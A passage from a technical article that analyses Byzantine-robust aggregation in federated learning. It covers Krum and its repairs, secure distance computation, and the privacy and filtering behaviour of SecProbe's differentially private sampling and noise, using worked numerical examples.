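Guessing too high also costs accuracy. Suppose seven of 16 clients send 1 and nine send 0. A rule that promises to tolerate seven attackers has to return 0, because the seven might all be attackers and the other nine agree exactly. But if all 16 are honest, the right answer is 0.44. Chen, Zhang and Huang show that the robustness coefficient κ of any rule designed for f̂ attackers is at least f̂ / (n − f − f̂), which grows with f̂. For the variant of Krum with one more neighbour, they prove an upper bound of

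κ = 6(n − f) / (n − f − f̂).

With 100 clients and 10 attackers, this is 6.75 if the server correctly assumes 10 attackers and 13.2 if it assumes 49. Overestimating this much about doubles Krum's worst-case bound, but underestimating can leave Krum with no bound, so it is safer to guess high when the number of attackers is uncertain.

The loss of accuracy from a wrong f̂, the assumed number of attackers, depends on how much the clients' data differ. Chen, Zhang and Huang trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. When four clients sent random noise, accuracy was about 10%, no better than chance, with f̂ at 2 or below, and 55% to 76% with f̂ at 4. With no attackers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy from 80% to 78% when clients had similar data, but from 66% to 43% when their data differed greatly.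 A high f̂ would probably affect Krum less, since Krum discards all but one update anyway.

The server can also estimate *f* from the distances. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025) describes rKrum, which sorts each client's squared distances to the others and looks for a jump by splitting the list in two where the values in each part vary least around that part's mean. In the seven-client example with two attackers at 5.0, the honest client at 1.1 has squared distances of 0.01, 0.01, 0.09, 0.16, 15.21 and 15.21. The split comes before the last two, which gives an estimate of 2.

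An attacker can distort this estimate. If one of the two attackers sends 1,000 instead of 5.0, its squared distance of almost a million is far larger than the others, so the best split isolates that client and the estimate falls to 1. Yang and Imam found such underestimates in practice. Their newer version, ArKrum, first removes distances far above the median, then averages the updates nearest the selected one. With 48 attackers among 100 clients, its accuracy was comparable to that of Krum and Multi-Krum in most of their tests. ArKrum still assumes that most clients are honest, and it may treat a gap between two honest groups with different data as a gap between honest clients and attackers.

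### An honest majority

No aggregation rule that uses only the updates can work if half the clients are Byzantine. If five clients send 1 and five send 5, the server cannot determine from the updates which group is honest. Allouah and colleagues therefore assume *f* < *n*/2 throughout their analysis. A server with trustworthy labelled examples could test both groups' updates on them.

Krum as first published needs slightly more, 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so ten clients can include three attackers but not four. The difference matters most in small federations of companies or hospitals. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested Krum with four clients. Setting *f* = 2 would leave each client with no neighbours to count, so the paper reports only *f* = 1. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it requires at least five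 clients for one attacker. Krum still cut the success rate of a backdoor attack by an order of magnitude, and to zero in two of five runs.

When the server samples clients, Krum's limit on malicious clients applies to each round's sample. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round. On average, two of the ten will be malicious, but about 11% of rounds will include four or more, which is too many for Krum. If 30 of the 100 are malicious, this happens in about 35% of rounds. Krum's guarantee will therefore sometimes not hold against an attacker who sends harmful updates in every round, even though a large majority of all clients are honest. Larger samples make this less likely.

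### Honest clients that resemble one another

Krum treats an update's distance from other clients' updates as a sign that it is bad, which makes sense only if honest updates lie close together. In the seven-client example, the honest client that sends 1.5 scores 0.50, the worst score of any honest client, so Krum does not select it. If this happens every round, the shared model learns nothing from that client's data.

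Attackers can use the spread among honest clients to influence which honest update Krum selects. If the two attackers send 0.7 instead of 5.0, the honest client at 0.8 has neighbours at 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 and scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. This is lower than the 0.09 scored by the client at 1.0, so Krum returns 0.8, well below the honest mean of 1.12.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack called mimic, in which every attacker copies the same honest client. If two attackers copy the client at 1.5, its score falls from 0.50 to 0.09, the same as that of the client at 1.0. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update.

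Krum can fail on non-IID data even without attackers. If six clients hold the value 1 and five hold −1, the mean is about 0.09, but Krum returns 1 every time. Larger batches, which Blanchard and colleagues suggest for noisy gradients, reduce the random error in each client's gradient but not the real differences between clients that cause this failure.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured both effects on MNIST:

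| Test | Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clients, no attackers | Average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 20 clients, no attackers | Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| 25 clients, 5 of them mimics | Average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| 25 clients, 5 of them mimics | Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

In the test without attackers, some digits were much rarer than others, and Krum's 89.9% corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. Under the mimic attack, the plain average did far better than Krum, because copying an honest client's update gives that client extra weight in the average but does not remove the other clients' updates.

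Krum does worse on harder images. Researchers often create non-IID data by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how similar the mixes are. The mixes are nearly alike at α = 10, while at α = 0.1 many clients have only a few classes. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Krum averaged 26% to 28% accuracy across attacks on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, which was lower than the accuracy from simply taking the median of each parameter.

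Krum's accuracy also varies widely between runs when the same few clients take part in every round. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) tested it on ADNI, a medical dataset that is naturally divided among institutions. With no attackers, the other rules all reached about 75% accuracy, while Krum's best and worst runs differed by 15%. The paper suggests that Krum keeps choosing among the same clients, and the one it chooses may or may not suit the final test. The aircraft-engine study likewise found that, within a given run, Krum tended to select the same client whichever attack the malicious client used.

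Every rule has some unavoidable error on non-IID data. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, each computed on all of that client's data. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a rule of robustness coefficient κ reaches a point where the squared length of the true gradient is at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks as training continues. They also prove that no method can guarantee better than a constant times (*f*/*n*)G², where *f*/*n* is the share of attackers. A good rule's error should therefore vanish as that share goes to zero, but Krum's need not, because its κ does not shrink with the share.

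### Mixing updates before running Krum

Two fixes address this without testing data by averaging some updates together before Krum compares them. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of *s*, and runs Krum on the group averages. This divides the variance of the honest inputs by *s*, but one attacker corrupts the average of a whole group, so the share of bad inputs can rise by a factor of *s*.

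If five of 100 clients are attackers and updates are averaged in groups of four, at most five of the 25 averages are bad, which Krum can handle. If two of seven clients are attackers, groups of two leave only four averages, and two of them may be bad, which is too many for Krum to work. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for Krum requires attackers to make up less than a quarter of the clients.

In nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, the server replaces each update with the mean of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself, and then runs Krum on the results. In the seven-client example with attackers at 5.0, the five updates closest to each honest client's are the five honest ones, so mixing changes each honest update to 1.12. It changes the attackers' updates to 2.76. Krum then returns 1.12, the mean of the honest updates, in which the client at 1.5 counts as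 much as any other honest client.

Mixing helps less when attackers stay close to the honest clients. With two attackers at 0.7, it raises Krum's output only from 0.80 to 0.86.

Allouah and colleagues compared the repairs on MNIST at α = 0.1, with four attackers among 17 clients. The table gives each rule's highest accuracy during training, averaged over five runs. Training without attackers reached 98%.

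| Attack | Krum | Bucketing and Krum | Neighbour mixing and Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 10% | 45% | 78% |
| Fall of Empires | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Label flipping | 13% | 56% | 93% |
| Sign flipping | 51% | 48% | 82% |
| Mimic | 87% | 95% | 98% |

The first two attacks add a small, consistent bias that is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates over many rounds. Krum alone did no better than guessing against either attack. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to bucketing, because when almost a quarter of participants are attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues' theory permits only groups of one, which means no bucketing.

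The theory for nearest-neighbour mixing is weaker than these results. Allouah and colleagues prove that it changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

8*f*(κ + 1) / (n − f).

With 100 clients, this lowers the bound for Krum from 6.06 to 0.57 when there is one attacker, but raises it slightly, from 6.75 to 6.89, when there are ten. The guarantee therefore improves only when attackers make up less than about a tenth of the clients, although the gains in the experiment were large at more than twice that share.

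SpectralKrum also works without testing data. It records recent global updates, finds the main directions in which they vary, and runs Krum along those directions only, where honest updates should lie closer together. It then rejects updates with an unusually large component in other directions. Tripathi and colleagues found that it helped against some attacks but had little advantage over simpler rules when attackers flipped labels, because the malicious updates followed the same directions as honest ones.

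### Distances without seeing the updates

Krum needs the distances between updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. The clients can let the server learn these distances without seeing the updates by computing them jointly on secret shares, which are pieces of data that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined.

Suppose one client's update is 3 and another's is 5. The first client picks a random slope, say 4, and forms the line 3 + 4*x*. The second picks 1 and forms 5 + *x*. Each sends one point on its line to each of three other clients, called helpers. The helpers receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 11 and 15 for the first line and 6, 7 and 8 for the second. No helper can work out an update from one point, because a line through that point could have any value at *x* = 0.

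Each helper subtracts its two numbers and squares the result, which gives 1, 16 and 49, three points on the curve (3*x* − 2)². The server fits the curve and finds its value at *x* = 0, which is 4, the squared distance between 3 and 5. Real schemes do the same with vectors of integers modulo a large prime, so a share reveals nothing about an update's size. They use more random terms to protect against several colluding helpers, and extra points so that the server can correct false answers.

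Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues build Multi-Krum on this idea. In their scheme, ByzSecAgg:

1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers, splits it into *K* pieces and publishes a short cryptographic commitment to each piece, which prevents it from changing the piece later.
2. Each client sends every other client a share that combines all *K* pieces with random vectors. The recipients check the shares against the commitments.
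3. Each client sends a second set of shares with the pieces in reverse order. Multiplying a share from the first set by one from the second produces a polynomial in which one coefficient is the squared distance. Random noise hides the other coefficients.
4. The server recovers the distances, runs Multi-Krum and announces which clients it selected.
5. Each client adds up its shares of the selected updates and sends the total to the server, which decodes the sum of those updates.

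Splitting the update makes each share *K* times shorter. With 100 clients, a million parameters, and protection against ten attackers, ten colluding clients and ten dropouts, the scheme allows *K* = 25. Each client then sends about 8 million numbers per round, compared with 1 million in ordinary federated learning and about 100 million in BREA, an earlier scheme. The commitments shrink even more, from a billion values to 11,300. The server receives only about 2.6 million numbers because most of the traffic is between clients, and that traffic could be a problem for phones with slow or expensive connections.

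The server still learns every pairwise distance, the identities of the selected clients and the sum of their updates. The distances determine where the updates lie relative to one another, so the server can tell which clients have similar updates and which one is unusual, but not what the updates contain. The scheme has to use Multi-Krum rather than Krum because Krum selects only one update, so the sum would reveal that client's update in full.

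*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) avoids this last problem by adding nearest-neighbour mixing, so that even if Krum selects only one candidate, that candidate is a mixture of many clients' updates. The server obtains the distances from secret shares and finds each client's nearest neighbours. It then retrieves the sum of those neighbours' updates through a query that hides from the clients which updates it is requesting. The clients mask their shares with a random vector that the server doesn't know, so the server cannot read the sums it retrieves. The server divides each masked sum into new shares and sends them to the clients, which remove the mask. Finally, the server runs Krum on the distances between the mixtures.

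The server now learns the final result and two sets of distances, one between the original updates and one between the mixtures. Unlike ByzSecAgg's privacy guarantee, this one does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. But it assumes that no client colludes with the server, and a single client could expose the sums by telling the server the shared random vectors. ByzSecAgg allows the server to collude with a limited number of clients. Egger and Bitar also require *n* to be greater than both 3*b* and 2(*z* + *b*), where *b* is the number of Byzantine clients and *z* the number who collude to spy on others. With 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine, *z* can be at most nine.

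Mixing improved accuracy in their tests on non-IID MNIST data with those 40 clients. Under the Fall of Empires attack, accuracy rose from 24% to 52% with Krum and from 46% to 60% with Multi-Krum. Under label flipping, it rose from 62% to 90% with Krum and from 87% to 89% with Multi-Krum. Egger and Bitar leave out another secure scheme, ByITFL, because it needs a public dataset on the server.

In their protocol, each client's traffic grows with *dn*², where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of clients, so 100 clients and a million parameters mean on the order of 10 billion numbers per client per round. To reduce this traffic, Egger and Bitar replace the gradient with a shorter summary. All clients move the model slightly along the same few random directions, and each reports how much the model's error changes. For RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters,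 they used five directions per round, so each client had to share five numbers instead of 355 million. With three attackers among 15 clients, the model still reached state-of-the-art accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, although training took 20,000 rounds.

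## How SecProbe scores client models and samples among them

SecProbe scores each client's model by how well it predicts the labelled examples on the server, whereas Krum compares distances. Zhao and colleagues designed SecProbe for groups like the hospitals in their cancer example. They expect a small number of clients to be unreliable, and only during some phases of training, so the server scores every client again each round.

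Zhao and colleagues also treat the quality of a client's data as a secret. A hospital may be willing to join a shared project but not want the other hospitals to learn that its records are full of errors. In the threat model, clients may try, alone or together, to infer one another's data and its quality. The server is honest-but-curious and doesn't collude with anyone. It sees every model and score, so SecProbe hides the quality of a client's data from the other clients but not from the server. Where clients don't trust the server with this information, Zhao and colleagues suggest anonymous communication, so that the server can score a model without knowing who sent it.

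Edemacu, Jang and Kim (2021), in *Reliability Check via Weight Similarity in Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Machine Learning*, object that the server can still infer something about the clients' training data from the testing dataset, and can recover more from the trained model. In their alternative, clients encrypt their weights in a way that still lets the server add them up. One client, the "model initiator", starts the training, and the server accepts another client's weights only if they point in nearly the same direction as the initiator's. This removes the testing dataset, but the scheme then depends on the initiator having good and typical data, which it assumes.

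### What the server does in each round

At the start, the server sends all clients the same initial weights. Each round then has five steps:

1. The clients train on their own data, with noise added for privacy, and upload all their weights.
2. The server waits until it has *M* models and tells the remaining clients to stop.
3. It runs each of the *M* models on the testing dataset and gives it a score *u*.
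4. It draws *K* of the *M* models at random without replacement, with better models more likely to be drawn.
5. It averages the *K* models and sends the result to all clients.

The server can use the first *M* models to arrive, which handles failed uploads well but presumably favours clients with fast hardware. It can instead pick *M* clients at random before training, so that the others don't train models that go unused. A client can leave once its model is accurate enough, and new clients can join at any time.

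The average in step 5 gives every drawn model the same weight. A hospital with 100,000 records therefore counts no more than one with 1,000, unlike in FedAvg. Clients that the server did not draw still receive the new model.

Scoring the models takes far more computation than sampling among them. With 30 models and 10,000 test examples, the server makes 300,000 predictions per round. Sampling takes time proportional to *KM*, or to *M* + *K* ln *M* with a better data structure.

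Clients could measure and report their own accuracy, but a client with wrong labels would be checking its model against those wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues say the server needs its own reliable dataset because scores on the clients' data would be unfair.

### The scores

For classification, *u* is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly, so it lies between 0 and 1.

For regression, where the model predicts a number such as a person's income, the score depends on the relative error. Let *t* be the number of test examples, yᵢ the true value for example *i*, and zᵢ the model's prediction. Then

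u = (1/t) × Σ ( 1 − |zᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ ).

A perfect prediction contributes 1, and one that is 20% off contributes 0.8. But the contribution has no lower limit, because a prediction can exceed the true value by any amount. Zhao and colleagues therefore want to cap each prediction at three times the true value, which keeps every contribution between −1 and 1.

The printed formula, however, replaces zᵢ with max(zᵢ, 3yᵢ), the larger of the two numbers, when a cap needs the smaller, min(zᵢ, 3yᵢ). If the true value is 0.5 and the model correctly predicts 0.5, the printed formula changes the prediction to 1.5 and scores it −1. Every prediction below 1.5 gets the same −1, so a perfect model can score the same as a useless one, and there is still no limit on how low a very large prediction can score. This is almost certainly an error in the write-up, because Zhao and colleagues say that scores range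 from −1 to 1, which is true only with min.

Even with min, the score penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. Predicting half the true value contributes 0.5, while predicting twice the true value contributes 0. A model that always predicts zero scores 0, and one that always predicts triple the true value scores −1. The formula also fails when the true value is zero, which the stated range for yᵢ, from 0 to 1, allows.

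### Why the server draws at random

Zhao and colleagues reject simply averaging the *K* best-scoring models because clients could compare their own weights with the new global weights and infer who has poor data.

Suppose there are three hospitals and the server averages the best two models. Hospitals A and B collude. For one parameter, A sent 1, B sent 3, and the new global value is 2, the average of the two. A and B can infer that the server left out hospital C because its model scored worst. If the server instead draws two of the three at random, C may have been left out by chance, so A and B can't be sure that its model scored worst.

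SecProbe makes this draw with the exponential mechanism, which comes from McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. The mechanism chooses one option from a list in a differentially private way. It picks option *r* with probability proportional to

exp( ε × u(r) / (2Δu) ),

where Δu, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change any option's score.

In *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, Ted explains the exponential with a poll for the best science-fiction book, where people can vote for as many books as they like. One book has 50 votes and another has 49. If the pollster always announces the leader, one more vote for the second book makes a tie and raises its chance of winning from zero to a half. Differential privacy lets one voter multiply a book's chance by at most e^ε, so no finite ε allows a jump from zero. If e^ε is 2, the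 second book must already have at least half the leader's probability. A book three votes behind needs three more voters to tie, so it must start with at least an eighth of the leader's probability.

The 2 in the denominator is needed when changing one record can raise some scores and lower others. The change can then increase an option's weight and reduce the total of all the weights, both of which increase that option's probability. When a new record can only move the scores in the same direction, as in the poll, the 2 is unnecessary.

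SecProbe makes *K* draws, so Zhao and colleagues give each draw a budget of ε/*K*. The chance of drawing client *m* is then proportional to

exp( ε × u(m) / (2KΔu) ),

and the *K* draws together use up ε.

To apply the mechanism they have to decide what counts as a record. They imagine a table with one row for each test example and one column for each of the *M* models. Each cell contains that model's prediction or, for classification, whether it was right. A record is one row. If a model has *c* correct answers out of *t*, one more row that it gets right raises its accuracy by

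(c + 1)/(t + 1) − c/t = (t − c) / (t(t + 1)).

The change in accuracy is largest when *t* = 1 and *c* = 0, where accuracy rises from 0 to 1/2. Zhao and colleagues therefore set Δu = 1/2 for classification. They set Δu = 1 for regression.

### The printed formula barely favours good models

The figures below are calculations from that formula, not results that Zhao and colleagues report. With ε = 1, *M* = 30 models, *K* = 15 draws and Δu = 1/2, each model's weight is exp(u/15). If half the models are 95% accurate and the other half are 10% accurate, which is no better than guessing among ten digits, the ratio of their weights is exp(0.85/15) ≈ 1.06. At each draw, the server is therefore only 6% more likely to pick a given good model than a given bad one. The 15 models it draws include about 7.35 bad ones on average, compared with 7.5 if it ignored the scores and drew at random.

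*Practical Differentially Private Top-$k$ Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) shows that drawing *K* options one after another with the exponential mechanism is equivalent to adding a type of random noise called Gumbel noise to every score and taking the *K* highest. In this example the noise has a standard deviation of about 19, while the scores lie between 0 and 1.

A smaller *K* gives each draw more of the budget, but this helps only a little. Even if the server draws a single model, a perfect one is only *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that gets everything wrong.

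The problem comes from the value of Δu, which is the worst case over testing datasets of every size, a dataset with one example. With *t* examples, one more can change a model's accuracy by at most 1/(*t* + 1), or about 0.0001 when *t* is 10,000. The server chooses the size of its dataset and has no obvious reason to keep it secret, so it could use this smaller value for Δu. If the size must stay secret, the server can score models by the number of correct answers instead of the share, because one more example changes that number by at most 1, whatever the size of the dataset.

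Earlier methods for private model selection are similar. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) describes how to choose among models trained with different settings by giving a model that makes *z* mistakes on held-out data a weight of exp(−εz/2). *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018) also treats validation scores as counts with small sensitivity, and adds noise inversely proportional to the size of the validation set.

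If SecProbe counted correct answers, the weight in the example would be exp(correct answers / 30). With 10,000 test examples, that is about exp(333u). The table shows how many times as likely the server is to pick the better of two models as the worse one in a single draw, with ε = 1 and *K* = 15.

| Scoring | 95% against 10% accuracy | 95% against 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As printed, Δu = 1/2 | 1.06 | 1.003 |
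| Correct answers out of 100 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 5.3 |
| Correct answers out of 10,000 | 10¹²³ | 2 × 10⁷ |

With 100 examples, about two of the 15 drawn models would be bad. With 1,000 or more, the server would almost never draw a bad model while any good ones remained.

The difference matters most when a client is malicious. SecProbe averages the drawn models without limiting their size, so a drawn client can use the takeover described at the start, sending 15 times its target minus an estimate of the sum of the other 14 models. Such an inflated model would normally predict very badly, but the server would still draw it in about 48% of rounds under the printed formula, compared with 50% for an ordinary client. If the server counted correct answers on a few thousand examples, the attack would almost always fail, because the attacker would have to send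 a model that also predicts well.

Zhao and colleagues write that the sampling can "eliminate the disturbance of unreliable participants as much as possible", and they report accuracy close to that of a model trained centrally on all the data. If their code used the printed formula, the sampling can't explain that accuracy. It would have to come from averaging many models, and from unreliable clients doing little harm because only part of their data was noise. If their code used a much smaller sensitivity, the sampling did favor reliable clients, but the paper describes a different method from the one they tested. Rerunning the experiments with a purely random draw of *K* models would show which is the case. These calculations use the preprint's formula, and the version published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2020 may give a different one.

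Even with sharper selection, whoever runs the server would still have to guess how many clients are bad, because the server always draws *K* models. If only ten of the 30 models are good and *K* is 15, at least five bad ones enter the average. *K* is SecProbe's counterpart to Krum's *f*. A server with testing data could avoid the guess by accepting every model above some minimum accuracy, but SecProbe does not do this.

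### Filtering by quality while hiding it

A smaller Δu would make the selection sharper, but that would reveal which clients have poor data, which the random draw was supposed to hide.

Zhao and colleagues' formal guarantee protects one row of the table, which is one test example. Test examples are not a major privacy concern, particularly if they come from a public dataset. The sensitive information is a client's quality, which is reflected in a whole column. If a hospital's model goes from 95% accuracy to 10%, thousands of cells in that column change at once, and a guarantee calibrated to one row of a large dataset provides very little assurance that such a change will stay hidden.

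The printed formula also happens to protect the whole column. With Δu = 1/2 the weight is exp(εu/*K*), so raising one client's accuracy from 0 to 1 multiplies its weight by e^(ε/K). This changes the probability of any particular draw by at most that factor, and the probability of any particular set of *K* clients by at most e^ε. The same bounds hold for regression, where the score ranges over 2 instead of 1 and Δu is 1. The flat weights therefore keep a client's quality secret, but they also make SecProbe a poor filter. In the example with three hospitals, if A and B are 95% accurate and C is 10% accurate, the server leaves C out 46% of the time, compared with 33% if C were as good as the others. A and B therefore learn little about C from a single round.

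If the server counted correct answers on 10,000 examples, the ε for a client's quality in the 30-client example would be 333 × 15 ≈ 5,000, which gives no privacy protection. A good client could still be left out of a round by chance, but the server would leave out a bad one almost every time.

Some conflict between the two aims is unavoidable. If the selection hides each client's quality with ε = 1, a client with worthless data must be at least 1/*e*, or 37%, as likely to be selected as it would be with perfect data. But SecProbe filters far less than this limit allows, since it selects the bad clients in the 30-client example about 96% as often as the good ones.

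A much simpler rule does better. The server could set a minimum accuracy and independently accept each client above it with probability 73% and each client below it with probability 27%. The acceptance probabilities differ by a factor of *e*, as do the rejection probabilities, so this rule also hides each client's quality with ε = 1. It works like randomised response, a survey technique in which people answer sensitive questions with some deliberate randomness. In the 30-client example, it would accept about 11 good models and four bad ones on average, compared with SecProbe's 7.65 and 7.35. Four bad models out of 15 accepted may still be too many, particularly if one is an attack, and a stricter filter needs a larger ε.

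### What many rounds reveal

Zhao and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee for the draw covers only one round and may weaken as training continues. If the same clients take part in every round with an ε of 1 per round, the total ε after 100 rounds is 100. The actual privacy loss is probably smaller, but an observer has 100 rounds in which to notice a client whose data is consistently bad.

Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, show how much an observer can learn even without seeing individual updates. Their observer knows which clients contributed to each round and can measure the accuracy of each new global model, but secure aggregation hides everything else. It keeps a running score for every client and applies three rules:

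- If a round improves the model more than the round before did, everyone in it gains a point.
- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, everyone in it loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

Suppose round 8 raises accuracy by one percentage point and round 9 raises it by three. Each client in round 9 then has its score raised by one, and each client in round 8 has its score lowered by one. A single round is weak evidence about any one client, because a good client may share the round with a bad one. The server draws a different group each time, so the effect of the other clients on a good client's score averages out over many rounds.

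To test the rules, Pejó and colleagues gave each client a different proportion of random labels, from 100% for the worst client to none for the best. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with 2 of 5, 5 of 25 or 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round. They compared the inferred ranking with the true one using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. With five clients, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.9. The rules did clearly better than chance in all 12 combinations, although less well with more clients. The clients' data was IID apart from the wrong labels. On non-IID data, a client with rare but correct examples might also lose points.

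SecProbe's server doesn't announce which *K* models it averaged, so its clients lack information that this observer needs. Somebody who knew only which *M* clients had uploaded a model would have a less precise signal, and would have nothing to compare if all clients uploaded in every round. To defend against such an observer, Pejó and colleagues recommend hiding who took part or having every client take part in every round, as well as differential privacy.

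Their result can also help a server filter updates. When Pejó and colleagues weighted clients by their inferred quality, training became smoother and the final model more accurate. A server can therefore use a testing dataset to identify poor clients without running individual clients' models, which SecProbe has to do. But this takes many rounds, so it works better for clients whose data is bad throughout training than for those whose data is bad only temporarily, the case Zhao and colleagues had in mind. It is also too slow to stop an attacker who needs only one round.

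### Weighting models by their test scores

If hiding clients' quality from one another isn't a priority, the server can use the scores directly. *On Safeguarding Privacy and Security in the Framework of Federated Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the server test each client's parameters and weight them in the average according to the result. The server then doesn't sample models at random, and it gives a mediocre model less weight instead of either including or excluding it.

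They do not give a formula for the weights. The simplest choice would be to make them proportional to accuracy. In the example with 15 models at 95% and 15 at 10%, the bad models would then have 9.5% of the total weight, compared with 49% on average in SecProbe as printed. This would be good enough for clients with noisy data but not for an attacker. A model at 10% accuracy would still have about 0.6% of the total weight, so an attacker could take over the average by multiplying its model's parameters by about 160. To prevent this, the server has to give zero weight to models that do no better than guessing, or limit the size of each update.

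Ma, Li and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with non-IID data. In the poisoning tests, some of the 30 clients sent either the reverse of their true parameters or random numbers between −1 and 1. Plain averaging lost accuracy as the number of malicious clients grew, and eventually failed. Their method reduced the damage, but it combined test-based weights with more local training by each client, and they found that more malicious clients meant more local training was needed. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the testing dataset. Two years later, Ma and Li proposed DeepSA as an alternative to such testing.

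## What SecProbe's privacy noise protects, and what its experiments showed

SecProbe's random draw is meant to hide which clients have poor data. It does not protect the clients' records, because every client uploads all its weights to the server, which can read them. Zhao and colleagues therefore have each client add noise while it trains, before it uploads anything.

In SecProbe, each client adds noise to its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and then trains on the noisy loss. This method is called the functional mechanism, and *Functional Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for regression. If the client added noise to its finished weights instead, it would need to know how far one record can move those weights to choose the right amount of noise. That is very hard to calculate when the weights come from an optimisation.

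### Adding noise to a loss

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts *y* as *wx*. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three records, whose values of *x* and *y* are (1, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.5, −1). The squared errors add up to

2.06w² − 2.34w + 1.25,

which is lowest at *w* ≈ 0.57. These three coefficients contain everything that training needs from the data.

The client adds independent random noise to each coefficient and finds the *w* that minimises the new function. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution that is symmetric around zero, and its average size is Δ/ε. The sensitivity, Δ, is the largest sum of absolute changes in the coefficients that replacing one record can cause. In the example, Δ is 8. The client can take any number of training steps on the noisy function without further privacy loss, because it doesn't use the records again.

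At ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 8, which is much larger than these coefficients. In about 39% of cases it makes the coefficient of w² negative, leaving the function with no minimum. But the coefficients grow with the number of records, while Δ stays at 8. With 300,000 similar records, the coefficient of w² would be about 206,000 and the noise would hardly matter. In tests on 370,000 American and 190,000 Brazilian census records, Zhang and colleagues found linear regression almost as accurate with the noise as without it. Sheng and Fang (2024), in *Differentially Private Log-Location-Scale Regression Using Functional Mechanism*, applied the mechanism to models that predict when machines will fail, and also concluded that achieving both good accuracy and satisfactory privacy requires a sufficiently large training dataset.

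### Turning a neural network's loss into a polynomial

The mechanism requires a loss that is a polynomial in the weights, but a neural network's loss is not a polynomial. For census data, Zhao and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of *b* units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the record's attributes and clips it to between 0 and 1, which gives h₁, …, h_b. The output layer combines these into a = h₁w₁ + … + h_b w_b, and the prediction is z = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The loss for one record is (z − y)².

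They expand this loss in powers of *a* around zero and drop everything beyond a²:

(z − y)² ≈ (y² − y + 1/4) + (1 − 2y)/4 × a + 1/16 × a².

The right-hand side equals (1/2 + a/4 − y)², so the cut amounts to replacing the S-shaped output function with its tangent at zero. This does little harm because the new loss is lowest at a = 4y − 2, which lies between −2 and 2, where the tangent and the curve differ by at most 0.12. In tests, the cut left the error on census data at 0.11. It lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 95.9% on MNIST and from 90.8% to 90.4% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

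Written out in terms of the output weights, the shortened loss has one coefficient for each weight and one for each product of two weights. A single record contributes at most 1/4 to each of the *b* linear coefficients and at most 1/16 to each of the b² quadratic ones. Replacing a record can change each by twice that, so

Δ = 2 × (b/4 + b²/16) = b/2 + b²/8.

The network in the experiments has 80 hidden units, which gives Δ = 40 + 800 = 840.

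### How the noise compares with the data

Each client computes a separate loss for each batch of 128 training records, so a linear coefficient of the loss is at most 128/4 = 32 and a quadratic one is at most 128/16 = 8. At ε = 1, the noise added to each coefficient has an average size of 840, which is 26 times the largest possible linear coefficient and 105 times the largest possible quadratic one. The noise on a linear coefficient is larger than 32 about 96% of the time.

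With this much noise, the loss falls without limit along about half of all directions in the space of output weights. Zhang and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale. They added a positive constant to the coefficients of the squared terms, then removed any direction in which the function still had no minimum. Zhao and colleagues mention neither step. If a client averages the noisy loss over the batch and uses their learning rate of 0.01, the noise makes the output weights grow by roughly 30% or more at each step, which compounds to more than a billionfold over the 100 steps of one round.

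By this calculation, training should fail, but Zhao and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as training without privacy, even at ε = 0.1, where the noise is ten times larger. The description and the results seem inconsistent. Perhaps the code added much less noise than the formula requires, which would mean that the reported accuracy was achieved with a weaker privacy guarantee.

Small batches are part of the problem. With 60 clients, each holds about 8,333 census records. If a client computed one loss over all of them, a linear coefficient could reach 2,083, about 2.5 times the average noise. Splitting the records into 65 batches uses no extra privacy budget, since each record is in only one batch, but every batch needs the full amount of noise. The network's width, *b*, matters even more, because Δ grows with its square. With ten hidden units, Δ would be only 17.5.

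The image networks fare worse. Their sensitivity is *b* + *b*²/4 per class, or 42,240 in total for 128 hidden units and ten classes, while the largest possible linear coefficient is 64.

### The first layer gets no noise of its own

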